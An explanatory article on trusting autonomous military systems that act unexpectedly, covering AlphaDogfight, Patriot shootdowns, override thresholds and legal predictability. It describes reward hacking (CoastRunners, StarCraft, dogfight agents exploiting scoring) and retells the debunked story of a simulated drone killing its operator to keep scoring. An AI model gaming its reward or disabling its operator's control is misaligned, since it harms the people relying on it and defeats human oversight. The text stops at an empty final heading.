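# Trust in autonomous military systems that depart from their script

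## What it means for a military system to go off script

An autonomous military system is a machine or program that carries out a military task without a person directing each step. Engineers specified in advance what older systems would do in each situation. Newer systems contain software that learns from data or simulation, or that plans its own way to a goal. They sometimes do things that no one explicitly programmed and that the operator did not expect. Such an action is unscripted behaviour, whether it is right or wrong.

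Armed forces are now buying systems that can behave this way. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a set of software agents meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders (Richard, Frase and colleagues, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, 2026). The US Air Force is flight-testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate one, complained in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) that operators still have no guidance on how to judge whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken".

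### Written rules and learned agents

On a routine patrol, an operator might tell an uncrewed aircraft to watch a rectangle of airspace. Under rule-based software, the aircraft flies along the edge from corner to corner, and engineers wrote every response in advance, such as turning to a set heading at a given point or going home when fuel falls below a given level. If the aircraft loses contact with its pilot, Search explains, it follows a fixed set of pre-approved actions, so the crew knows beforehand what it will do. A rule-based weapon likewise fires when its sensors measure a condition on its list. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, calls this kind of software symbolic AI and credits it with precision and explainability on well-defined problems. Surprises are also easy to interpret, because if the machine does something that is not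 on the list, something has probably broken.

A learned agent has no such list. Its choices come from training, usually of a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. In symbols, a = f(x; w), where x is the current inputs (position, speed, map, sensor readings), w is the numbers set by training, and a is the resulting action. One common way to set w is reinforcement learning. The software tries actions in simulation, a rule called the reward scores the results, and training adjusts w to increase the total long-run reward. The designers write the reward and choose the practice conditions, but they don't write the individual turns.

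Roff and Danks, in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, distinguish autonomy in planning from autonomy in learning. Even without learning, a planner built entirely from hand-written rules can produce a route that nobody anticipated.

Suppose that one corner of the rectangle closes, a square 10 kilometres on a side. Search observes that the change makes little difference to a human pilot. Rule-based software needs new waypoints or a rule for closures. For the agent, the number of possible routes grows sharply, and it may cut the corner to cover more ground. The aircraft leaves the edge 10 kilometres before the closed square, flies a diagonal that just touches the square's inner corner, and rejoins the edge 10 kilometres beyond the square. The diagonal is about 28 kilometres long, compared with 40 along the edges. The operator, in the cockpit of the accompanying fighter, sees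 the aircraft turn too early and point at the corner of the forbidden airspace.

### Four causes of the same turn

The turn may be a good solution that the operator did not foresee. All the skipped ground lies within about 7 kilometres of the diagonal, so if the sensors see that far to the side, the aircraft misses nothing and saves 12 kilometres on every lap. The best-known case of this kind is a move in the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line against the champion Lee Sedol, although players learn to use it only on the third or fourth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such surprises, reports that players first thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game and has since become part of ordinary Go knowledge.

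Good solutions of this sort can also look reckless. Dharna and colleagues note that agents trained on reward seek the best average result, and find their gains by using up the margin that human experts often keep against the worst case. The diagonal does this by leaving no clearance from the closed square. Whether it is still a good solution depends on how much harm a navigation error of a few hundred metres would do.

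A malfunction can produce the same turn. A bug in the latest software update may have corrupted the map, so that the aircraft follows a boundary that does not exist. Search warns that even perfect training data would not protect an agent from such a bug. Less obviously, the computed action can be poor even when every component works, because the inputs differ from those in training, a problem engineers call distribution shift. Search suggests that an agent trained on rectangular areas might adapt more easily to a different mission than to a non-rectangular area.

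The third possibility is that the agent, without any malfunction, is faithfully pursuing a badly specified goal. Suppose that the reward is based on square kilometres swept per hour, and that the sensors see only 3 kilometres to the side. The diagonal then leaves some ground unwatched on every lap, but this does not lower the reward, which measures only how much ground the aircraft covers. The commander may have cared most about the unwatched strip beside the closure. Dharna and colleagues give the classic example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which researchers used the game's score as the reward. The trained agent never finished the course. It circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, while it caught fire and hit other boats, and it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In the combat game StarCraft II, agents that earned reward for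 damaging enemy shields let the shields recharge so that they could damage them again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an example closer to the patrol: a drone that earns reward for coverage hovers near its users while its battery drains to a dangerous level. The same work reports a formal definition in which a reward is "hackable" if increasing it can reduce the true objective.

Last, the early turn may come from several systems interacting. Suppose a second uncrewed aircraft flies in the neighbouring area and both aircraft have a rule to keep their distance. When the neighbour swings wide of the closed corner, the patrol aircraft gives way by turning early, though neither aircraft would have caused the turn alone. This is called emergent behaviour because it arises from interactions between parts and is hard to predict from the parts separately. Richard and colleagues describe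 a planning system in which separate agents work out supply, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is valid by itself, but the three may be based on different positions and timetables for the same forces, a defect that exists only once the plans are combined.

Each cause calls for a different response. The operator should leave a good solution alone, but should take over a malfunctioning aircraft and ground it. If the goal is bad, an override (an intervention that stops or replaces what the system is doing) prevents the turn for one lap, but the aircraft will make it again on the next until someone rewrites the reward. If the problem is an interaction between two aircraft and the fault lies in the spacing rule they share, replacing either aircraft won't fix it.

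### Why the operator often cannot tell in time

At 800 kilometres an hour, the patrol aircraft reaches the corner of the closed square about a minute after it turns, so the operator has about a minute to find the cause. The heading is the same in all four cases. Richard and colleagues describe the same difficulty in command software that reorders priorities during an operation. The visible result is the same whether the change follows from new intelligence or from a misreading of the commander's intent.

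Inspecting the software seldom explains why a system went off script, because people can't read reasons from the numbers in a neural network. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, expects military systems to become more opaque as they become more capable. Even experts may not find an explanation quickly. After AlphaGo's famous move, people in DeepMind's London office who had worked on the program spent an hour or two debating what its plan might be. Replaying the situation may not reproduce the behavior either, since some of these systems give different outputs for identical inputs, and some carry memory between missions, so the software has changed slightly since the original action.

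An operator may also be too busy to give frequent commands. Search imagines a fighter pilot who, while racing to intercept an enemy, can spare only one command to the uncrewed aircraft every five minutes. Beyond the range of the radio link, the operator may be unable to send any commands. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that with an autonomous weapon, this could leave no one able to halt a mistaken attack once it has begun.

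Search met a mild version of the problem during the first live flight of the shared autonomy software on one of these aircraft. The agent had to hold a height and speed inside a defined area and decide which way to turn. When it made an inappropriate turn, Search commanded a heading that the team had planned beforehand, to lower the risk of a collision. He did not need to know why the aircraft had turned. But he had an expert on call and a safe heading ready, and he expects to have neither in combat.

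### Trust, trustworthiness and calibrated trust

An operator who cannot tell what caused the turn has to rely on a general view of the machine. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when something is at stake. Balis and O'Neill find that most definitions include a sense of vulnerability. Some scholars object to applying the word to machines, because a machine has no motives and so cannot show goodwill or betray anyone. Balis and O'Neill keep the word but use it to mean only positive expectations of how the system will behave, which is enough for the patrol example.

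Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves to be relied on, whatever people feel about it. People can trust a system more than it deserves or less. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, Lee and See call the first overtrust and the second distrust. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the machines could have offered. The *Royal Majesty* case also shows that a failure need not look surprising, so an operator who checks only surprising behavior will miss a slow drift.

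Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with the system's actual performance in the situation at hand. It is mostly hard because the situation can change while the system stays the same. An operator with calibrated trust would rely heavily on the patrol agent inside the plain rectangle, where it has flown hundreds of laps, and less after the corner closes, even though the aircraft and software are the same. Lee and See call this ability to trust one function or mode more than another "specificity". It requires a record of performance, and Richard and colleagues point out that operators can calibrate their reliance only against a defined baseline. An unscripted action is close to the worst case for calibration, because the operator has probably never seen the system do it.

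Roff and Danks trace the problem to two kinds of trust among soldiers. Soldiers can trust equipment if they know what it will do. To trust one another, they also need to know why, because battle brings situations that no training could cover. An autonomous weapon that adapts to new situations fits neither kind of trust well, because its actions are hard to predict and it has no human-like beliefs or desires from which a comrade could infer its reasons. Roff and Danks therefore expect soldiers to trust near-future weapons less as those weapons become more autonomous.

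### Performance trust and moral trust

Trust also has more than one dimension. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman first assumed it had two, one about ability and one about character. To test this, they asked ordinary people to place 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled", "reliable" and "honest", on a scale between trust in a capacity and personal trust. As Malle and Ullman (2023) report in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, the answers fell into four groups, to their surprise: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust, and the last two make up moral trust. A later sorting study with 92 participants added a fifth group, benevolence, to moral trust.

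The finer divisions are less well supported than the broad one. When people rate an actual robot or person, their scores on the separate groups tend to rise and fall together, and Malle and Ullman acknowledge that statistical analysis of such ratings typically finds only two factors. They also let participants answer "Does Not Fit". People choose this answer more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items, which is reasonable because a quality like sincerity is hard to apply to an autopilot.

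Moral trust still matters for weapons, as a targeting example from Wood shows. One system reliably and capably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them, but it does not account for nearby civilians. Another has safeguards that make it hold fire when civilian deaths are likely, so it strikes less dependably. A commander who judges the systems by vehicles destroyed will prefer the first. But the law of war often requires restraint, because its principle of proportionality forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. The second system is the better weapon on moral grounds. Wood concludes that it is a mistake to rank the two systems' trustworthiness on a single scale. He adds that trust also depends on the mission, since peacekeepers might find a highly lethal drone deeply untrustworthy, while a regular army fighting an equal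 opponent might trust it a great deal.

A surprise can also lower one part of performance trust while raising another. In the 16-item version of the scale, which the HRI Scale Database reproduces under *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), "predictable" and "consistent" belong to the reliable group, and "skilled" and "competent" to the capable group. If the patrol aircraft's diagonal turns out to be a good solution, it counts against the agent's reliability but in favour of its capability. One person may therefore say that the turn damaged their trust and another that it strengthened theirs, and both may be describing it accurately.

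### Three positions

Search recommends that operators expect surprises and judge each one on its merits. In its 2021 recommendations, *Autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls on states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) sets out an intermediate arrangement in which the machine chooses how to reach the goal but stays within the commander's intent, fixed risk thresholds and failsafe procedures.

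These sources discuss different kinds of machines. Search looks forward to agents that control an aircraft from engine start to landing, but he excludes selecting targets and releasing weapons. Those two functions concern the ICRC, which objects in its 2026 position paper to weapons whose user cannot determine in advance who or what they will strike, or exactly when and where. One could consistently accept the diagonal on patrol and forbid the same freedom in an attack.

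Where they do meet, the disagreement is about facts as much as principles. Do operators under pressure rely on such systems, and override them, at the right times? Does an explanation help them tell a good surprise from a bad one, or only make the action sound reasonable? Can a system detect that it has left the conditions it was tested in? How well do tests of one aircraft predict what twenty will do together?

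## The view that operators should learn to accept surprises

Search makes the fullest case for accepting surprises. In autumn 2025 he stood by during test flights of the YFQ-42A, a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to take over if the agent went wrong. He compares the work to handling a dog. The pilot hands the flying to the agent with one keystroke and from then on only supervises. His instinct as a test pilot was to stop anything he did not expect. He came to think that this instinct suits older machines better than agents, because an agent's behaviour can be unexpected and still correct.

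On this view, a surprise from rule-based software is probably a fault, but engineers build an agent to find workable solutions that its operator may not think of. An operator who stops every surprising action therefore removes what the agent adds and keeps only the actions that a rule or a remote pilot could have supplied. Search says that an air force buying an agent is paying for improvisation, and that one that won't allow it should buy more remote-controlled drones or air-to-air missiles.

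He also thinks that giving operators no guidance is itself a choice. He expects unguided operators to fall back on intuition under the stress of combat and reject whatever they do not understand. They would lose good solutions along with the faults, and nobody would notice, because nobody sees what a cancelled solution would have achieved.

Armed forces already give people some of this latitude. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), a manual of training rules, makes compliance mandatory but leaves room for aircrew judgement in situations it does not clearly define. Pilots can extend the same trust to a human wingman because they know what the training schools teach and what a reasonable person would assume. Search accepts that pilots cannot rely on this knowledge with an agent, and proposes that they rely on its measured tendencies instead.

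His own flying supports only part of the argument. The inappropriate turn that he overrode came on the first live flight with the autonomy core, the software that all these aircraft share. The flying would have been easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot, so surprises happen even on simple tasks. But this surprise was a bad one, and he was plainly right to stop the turn, because it risked a mid-air collision and would have added little to the test. His example of a good surprise, the patrol aircraft that cuts the corner of its area, is hypothetical.

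### The agent manual

Search also uses the corner-cutting aircraft to argue for a new kind of manual. Under current guidance, he writes, the behaviour would lead to a change in Air Force-wide rules, an amendment to that aircraft's manual, or no fix at all. Yet the same autonomy core may fly on several types of aircraft. He proposes a single "agent manual" for supervising agents on any airframe, so that every fleet can use the diagnosis once someone has made it. The Air Force already publishes manuals of this kind for flight testing and for evacuating casualties by air.

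Search considers and rejects some easier options. Senior leaders could tell units how to use the systems in combat, but he thinks the people who fight should decide what is valuable. Aircraft manuals could include a warning to expect the unexpected, but that is too vague to help crews. The Pentagon could amend Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, but it is too general for rules about parts of a system. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for the new aircraft, but Search has reviewed them and finds no guidance on telling a good surprise from a fault.

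The manual would first classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent. A pilot who has flown close air support in an F-16 for 20 years might struggle to switch to strike missions in a B-2 bomber. The agent only computes outputs from inputs, without dividing its work by aircraft or mission type, so it is more useful to classify smaller tasks, such as staying clear of an airspace boundary or timing a weapon release. Before a mission, planners would compare the inputs they expect with those the agent received in training.

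Next, the manual would replace intuition with probabilities. Simulators would show how reliable the agent is on each task, and operators would adjust for differences between simulated and live conditions, such as the quality of the sensor data. Search concedes that combining these into usable figures will not be easy.

The last element is the operator's attention, which he treats as one of the agent's inputs. When people ask how many drones he can fly at once, he answers one if he is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if they are patrolling fixed areas. A task should therefore get a higher difficulty rating when it needs more commands than the operator has time to give. The same patrol might be acceptable under a controller on the ground but too risky under a fighter pilot during an intercept.

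### A surprise that beat a fighter pilot

The manual is still a proposal, and the best-known surprise by learned agents in air combat dates from the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final in August 2020. Eight teams had spent less than a year training agents to fly simulated F-16s in one-against-one dogfights with guns only. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the trials were meant to earn the respect of fighter pilots, as a step towards teams of people and machines.

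Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16 to 4 in the last round between machines. Its agent then met an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights. According to the organisers' own account, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), it won mainly through quick kills at the merge, when two fighters first pass each other head-on. Banger lasted longest in the fifth fight, when he manoeuvred hard out of the plane of the engagement, but he never got a shot on target.

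Heron's agent turned straight towards its opponent, kept its gun pointed at it and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, reported that it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots are not allowed to practise this. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, explained in The Aviationist's *Let's Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020) that Air Force pilots must stay 500 feet apart and must not take gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, where 180 is exactly head-on. The agents routinely broke both limits. The distance rule prevents accidents and is also useful in war, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

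Javorsek called the violations "exactly what we want", because the agents could explore tactics that people rule out as too risky. Six years later, Search argued that operators should take much the same attitude in flight.

### Insight or artefact

In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander was more impressed than dismissive of the AI agent's wins. He explained that Navy training rules forbid gunshots from the front, so most pilots have no habit of trying them. A head-on pass leaves about three seconds to track, judge and shoot while avoiding the other aircraft. He counted 15 valid uses of the gun by the agent and none by the human. But he noted that the agent always had perfect information, and that rules of engagement, which limit when a pilot may fire, played no part.

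The third difference he noted between the simulator and a real aircraft was the lack of acceleration forces, which probably helped the human. The last fight included a long turn at 9 G, nine times the force of gravity, in which a pilot in a real aircraft has to tense the legs and abdomen to stay conscious. But The Aviationist notes that pilots also use noise and G-forces to sense what an aircraft is doing, and Banger had to fly without them.

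Other critics thought the contest too narrow. Hunt, in *Welcome to the future of air combat*, points out that it had no missiles, radar, wingmen or concerns about fuel. The agent had to look only five to ten seconds ahead, and Hunt thinks that looking no further would almost certainly lose a real battle with many aircraft. He faults commentators who treated the test as proof, but not the organisers, since a first test should have few variables.

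The scoring rules matter more than any of these omissions. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe them from inside the Lockheed team that finished second. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone, 2 degrees wide, extending from its nose. There was no trigger to pull and no bullet to miss. The damage per second depended on the distance d in feet:

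D = (3000 − d) / 2500, for d between 500 and 3,000, and zero otherwise.

The rate is 0.2 at 2,500 feet and 1 at 500 feet, so the reward was greatest at the distance where human pilots are required by the safety rule to stay away. If an aircraft crosses the 2,500 feet of the scoring zone in the Navy commander's three seconds, it then has about 0.6 seconds to avoid a collision. The agent could manage this because it received the opponent's position and speed without sensor noise and could adjust its controls 50 times a second. Pope and colleagues list two ways to lose, gun damage and flying below 1,000 feet, and mention no penalty for a collision or debris.

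The final shows how much the tactic depended on these rules. Lockheed's agent had its nose on the target 7 percent more often than Heron's but lost because it fired from farther away and did less damage. Inside 800 feet, it tended to break off and position itself for the next pass, while Heron's kept attacking. In most fights, Lockheed's agent did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange, and Heron's finished with little health left. When Lockheed's agent did survive, it usually gained the better position and kept it. The simulation gave the winner a full win no matter how damaged it was, but with real cannon, two aircraft that hit each other that often would probably both be lost. Pope and colleagues say that nose-to-nose attacks are not feasible where self-preservation is paramount. Their agent lost the final, which gives them a reason to say so, but the damage formula supports their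 claim.

Even so, the result suggested that a training rule against shots from the front, meant to keep pilots safe, had become a habit that an opponent could exploit. According to the former F-16 pilot C. W. Lemoine, as reported by The Aviationist, Banger mostly manoeuvred for a shot from behind and did not try one from the front even when he had the chance. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0, with shots from the front and the side, so the human pilots' losses did not depend on Heron's extreme style.

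AlphaGo's famous move came from practice under the same rules that governed its match, so a move that won in practice was good in the match as well. The dogfight agents practised in a simplified model of air combat and could exploit its simplifications. Their head-on attack worked well in the simulation, but for real combat it was only a hypothesis worth testing. Smithsonian magazine's *Does a Fighter Pilot Have to Be Human?* (2024) reports that agents have since flown live dogfights in the X-62A, an experimental jet derived from the F-16. Separating the insight in the head-on attack from the artefacts of the simulation required the published scoring rules, the video and the comments of several pilots, none of which an operator would have in flight.

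### When to override

An operator who cannot settle what a surprise is can still ask whether leaving it alone is a good bet. Let p be the chance that the surprise is a fault, L the loss if it is, and G the gain if it is a good solution. Suppose that an override costs nothing and prevents the loss, but also gives up the gain. Its value is then zero. Leaving the agent alone is worth, on average,

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

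The operator should override when this is negative, which happens when

p > G / (G + L).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patrol aircraft's short cut gains 1 unit if it is sound and that a breach of the closed airspace loses 20. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 5 percent, so the operator should let the turn continue if a smaller share of such surprises are faults, and stop it otherwise. The formula supports neither "always override" nor "always accept", and this is the best argument for Search's advice to judge surprises on their merits.

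Combat can raise the threshold. Search imagines an autonomous wingman that saves a pilot's life by distracting an opponent. Calling it back would leave the pilot exposed, so the override would do harm, C, and the threshold becomes (G + C) / (G + L). With C at 5 units and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold rises from about 5 percent to 29 percent. There was no such harm on Search's test flight, and he was right to act quickly.

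The difficulty is knowing p, the share of surprises that are faults. A map of the agent's reliability gives only the share of all actions that are faults. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 turns, 200 of which surprise the operator, and 20 of those 200 are faults. If there are no other faults, the agent is right 99.8 percent of the time. But p is 10 percent, twice the threshold, so the operator should override every surprising turn.

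A quick check can change whether the operator should intervene. Suppose the operator can see whether the projected track stays out of the closed airspace, and 90 percent of the good surprises pass this check but only 20 percent of the faults do. Then 162 of the 180 good surprises pass, and so do 4 of the 20 faults. Among the turns that pass, p falls from 10 percent to 4 in 166, or 2.4 percent, and the operator should leave them alone. An agent manual could be most useful as a source of such checks. But checking takes attention, and for a pilot who has none to spare, p stays at 10 percent. In that case, someone has to decide before take-off whether to give the agent the task at all.

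Evidence about p also accumulates slowly because surprises are rare. The table shows how many surprises in a row would have to turn out well before an operator could be 95 percent confident that p is below the threshold. It assumes that the cases are independent and that the software and conditions stay the same, so a software update could restart the count.

| Loss compared with gain | Override if p exceeds | Surprises in a row without a fault |
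|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 5 |
| 20 times | 4.8% | about 60 |
| 100 times | 1.0% | about 300 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

Simulation can supply the larger numbers, but only for faults the simulator reproduces. The AlphaDogfight simulation, for example, would have recorded thousands of head-on attacks as successes.

The table also shows how much the view depends on modest stakes. If an uncrewed aircraft is cheap and flying alone, the loss may be only a few times the gain, and a handful of good experiences justifies some patience. Beside a crewed fighter, the loss includes a pilot's life. If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, an operator would in practice have to stop nearly every surprise, which is the habit Search wants to break. The agents he foresees would fly whole missions but would not select targets or employ weapons, and that limit would keep many of the largest losses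 out of the calculation. However, his manual would also rate the timing of a weapon release, so the agents' role is not fully separate from the use of weapons. Even with a reliable p, the formula would not fit an attack on the wrong people well, because those people bear the loss and have no share in the gain.

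## The view that weapons must behave predictably

An operator can weigh the gain from an unexpected shortcut against the risk, but many lawyers, safety researchers and campaigners oppose letting a machine take that risk in an attack. Some base their objections on the law of war and some on criminal responsibility. Others worry about the safety of friendly troops, or about every weapon of a type running the same software. These arguments require different kinds of predictability and have different weaknesses.

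### What a commander has to foresee

The law of war requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions and avoid disproportionate civilian harm. They make these judgements before the attack, so each one is partly a prediction. To compare the expected harm with the expected military advantage, they need to know roughly what the weapon will hit, where and when. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know this, because sensor data and a stored description of the target determine it after launch. The ICRC argues that this uncertainty makes the law hard to obey.

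The argument allows some uncertainty. An artillery gunner cannot say where a particular shell will land, but knows how widely the shells scatter and can judge whether a village lies inside that area. The ICRC's 2021 recommendation sets a similar standard, which would rule out weapons whose *effects* nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A missile could meet this standard if it took an unexpected route to the right tank, but not if it flew as expected and then hit a tractor instead.

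A weapon that uses machine learning is harder to judge than a gun because its test results may not hold elsewhere. Suppose it attacks the wrong object in 5 of 1,000 desert trials. A commander in a similar desert can use that error rate of half a percent to estimate the expected harm. In a town at dusk, the true rate might be half a percent or 20 percent, so the commander has no reliable estimate of harm to weigh. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) is a study of safety rather than law, but it assumes that militaries could lawfully use autonomous weapons in a few settings, such as undersea or against military vehicles with no civilians present, if they tightly limit where and how long the weapons operate. The legal argument therefore supports limits on place, time and target at least as well as it supports a complete ban.

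A forecast of what a weapon will do can also become outdated before the weapon arrives. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and it is unclear whether that approval covers hunting for single tanks across the area. The drones could attack something the commander never considered, even if they work perfectly.

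### Responsibility for an act nobody foresaw

If an attack breaks the law, a court needs someone to hold responsible. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, tests this with an invented case. A lieutenant who has lost several men to snipers orders an autonomous weapon to strike any sniper nest it detects. The weapon had been used in an earlier war, where snipers often used houses of a certain kind. It mistakes a similar house for a nest and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the street would have ruled the house out, because glare from a glass building spoils the view from it when patrols pass.

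A general sent the weapon to the war, a major assigned it to the platoon and the lieutenant gave the order. All three had given similar orders before without trouble. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, an officer is guilty only if he or she knew, or should have known, that the violation would occur. Scherer explains that the officer must have had information pointing to that type of violation, not just a general sense that something might go wrong. A soldier trained on one howitzer can use any other of the same model, but to foresee what a learning weapon will do, an officer must also know what that individual weapon has learned in earlier battles.

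An obvious remedy is to stop the software from learning once it leaves the factory, so that every copy behaves alike and officers can learn from the whole fleet's record. But this does not help with a rare fault that has never appeared. If such a fault then causes a violation, a long clean record even protects the officers from blame, because it gave them good reason to expect none.

Another answer is to blame the decision to deploy. An officer who sends a weapon into a town, knowing that nobody has tested it in towns, has arguably acted recklessly before the weapon fires. This answer works only for known gaps in testing. States can also be responsible when no individual is guilty. According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), the UN's position is that neither states nor people can transfer their responsibility to a machine.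 Scherer does not think the problem is insoluble and wants new rules that state what supervision an officer owes. So the argument shows a gap in the present law, which legislators could narrow without making the weapon more predictable.

Closing that gap would not save the ten civilians. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, argues more generally that rules about responsibility do little to prevent harm that no one intended.

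### The Patriot shootdowns

Friendly forces also have to predict one another's behaviour. A pilot flying home past an air-defence battery relies on it to hold its fire, and the battery's crew rely on the pilot to follow the agreed route and send the right identification signal. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft twice in eleven days, killing three airmen.

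The Patriot is an American missile system that defends an area against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software labeled each radar track by comparing the track's speed, height and path with written criteria rather than learned ones. The crew could approve each shot or let the system fire by itself.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The air-defence software labelled it an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so its operators saw what looked like a missile coming for them. They sent an electronic challenge and received no friendly reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

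The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes:

- The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without warning its crew, and the battery lacked the codes for another identification mode.
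- The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew worked without the wider picture of the airspace.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18 near Karbala. This time the operators' screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre recounts in a later book, *Army of None* (2018), that a command post ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not intend to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

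In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units and the Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. If every unit had tracked every sortie, there would have been nearly 2.5 million encounters, so two mistaken shootdowns correspond to fewer than one error in a million. A tester would need about three million faultless encounters in a row to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was that low. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

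These cases support the demand for predictability, but they also show that written rules do not satisfy it. An engineer with the criteria could have worked out how the software would label a steeply descending jet, but the pilot could not, and the crew did not know how loose the criteria were. Friendly forces need a weapon that the people around it can predict with the information they have. Pilots who cannot count on a friendly battery to hold its fire may start to defend themselves against it. The day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.

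Roff and Danks suggest that soldiers can trust a truly unpredictable weapon neither as equipment nor as a comrade. If so, commanders have good reason to refuse it, because they coordinate their forces by assuming what each part will do. Armies would then reject the worst weapons without a treaty, but only if commanders knew those weapons were unpredictable. The army that deployed the Patriot thought it dependable and trained its crews accordingly.

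### One flaw in every copy

Scharre worries mainly about how much damage a failure could do. He divides control into the ability to predict what a system will do, including when it will fail, and the ability to correct it when it does. Operators can tolerate some unpredictability if they can correct the system quickly. Search's inappropriate turn did no harm because he had a safe heading ready. When correction is slow, the damage grows with the hazard of the task and the time it takes someone to step in. A weapon that needs approval for each attack stops after every one, but an autonomous weapon could, at worst, keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

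Shared software increases the danger of unpredictable behavior because one flaw can make many weapons fail at once. If 50 human crews each have a 1 percent chance of a grave error on any day, and their errors are independent, one crew errs every two days on average, and the chance that ten or more err on the same day is below one in ten billion. If 50 weapons instead share a flaw that is triggered on 1 percent of days, the average number of errors is the same, but all 50 weapons err on the same day. If each weapon attacks a wrong target every minute and the operators need five minutes to understand and stop the problem, the weapons make 250 wrong attacks. Scharre calls the extreme case mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side. Hacking or an ordinary software error could cause it.

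Better testing would make such failures rarer, but neither Scharre nor UNIDIR expects it to make them impossible. Both draw on the theory of "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed from studying hazardous technologies. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between the parts, so a small fault spreads before anyone can respond. UNIDIR expects many autonomous weapons to have both properties, and points to Chernobyl and the two lost space shuttles as failures that happened despite careful design, training and backup systems. The comparison is suggestive, but Perrow's theory explains why such accidents happen without estimating how often, so it gives no failure rate for weapons.

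Shared software has an advantage too, since one repair can reach every copy. Search's agent manual relies on this. But the repair comes after the fault has first caused harm. An air force could limit that initial harm by installing updates on a few aircraft at a time, though crews would then have to learn to anticipate two versions of the agent.

### The 2023 drone story

People often cite another case as evidence of what an unpredictable weapon might do. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, when the operator forbade a strike, the drone killed the operator because he was keeping it from earning points. When the trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

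No such test took place. After the story spread around the world, Hamilton said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. The story is therefore not evidence of how real drones behave. It is a sound enough warning about badly specified rewards, but the boat that circled in its lagoon is an example of the same problem that researchers actually observed.

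### What US policy requires

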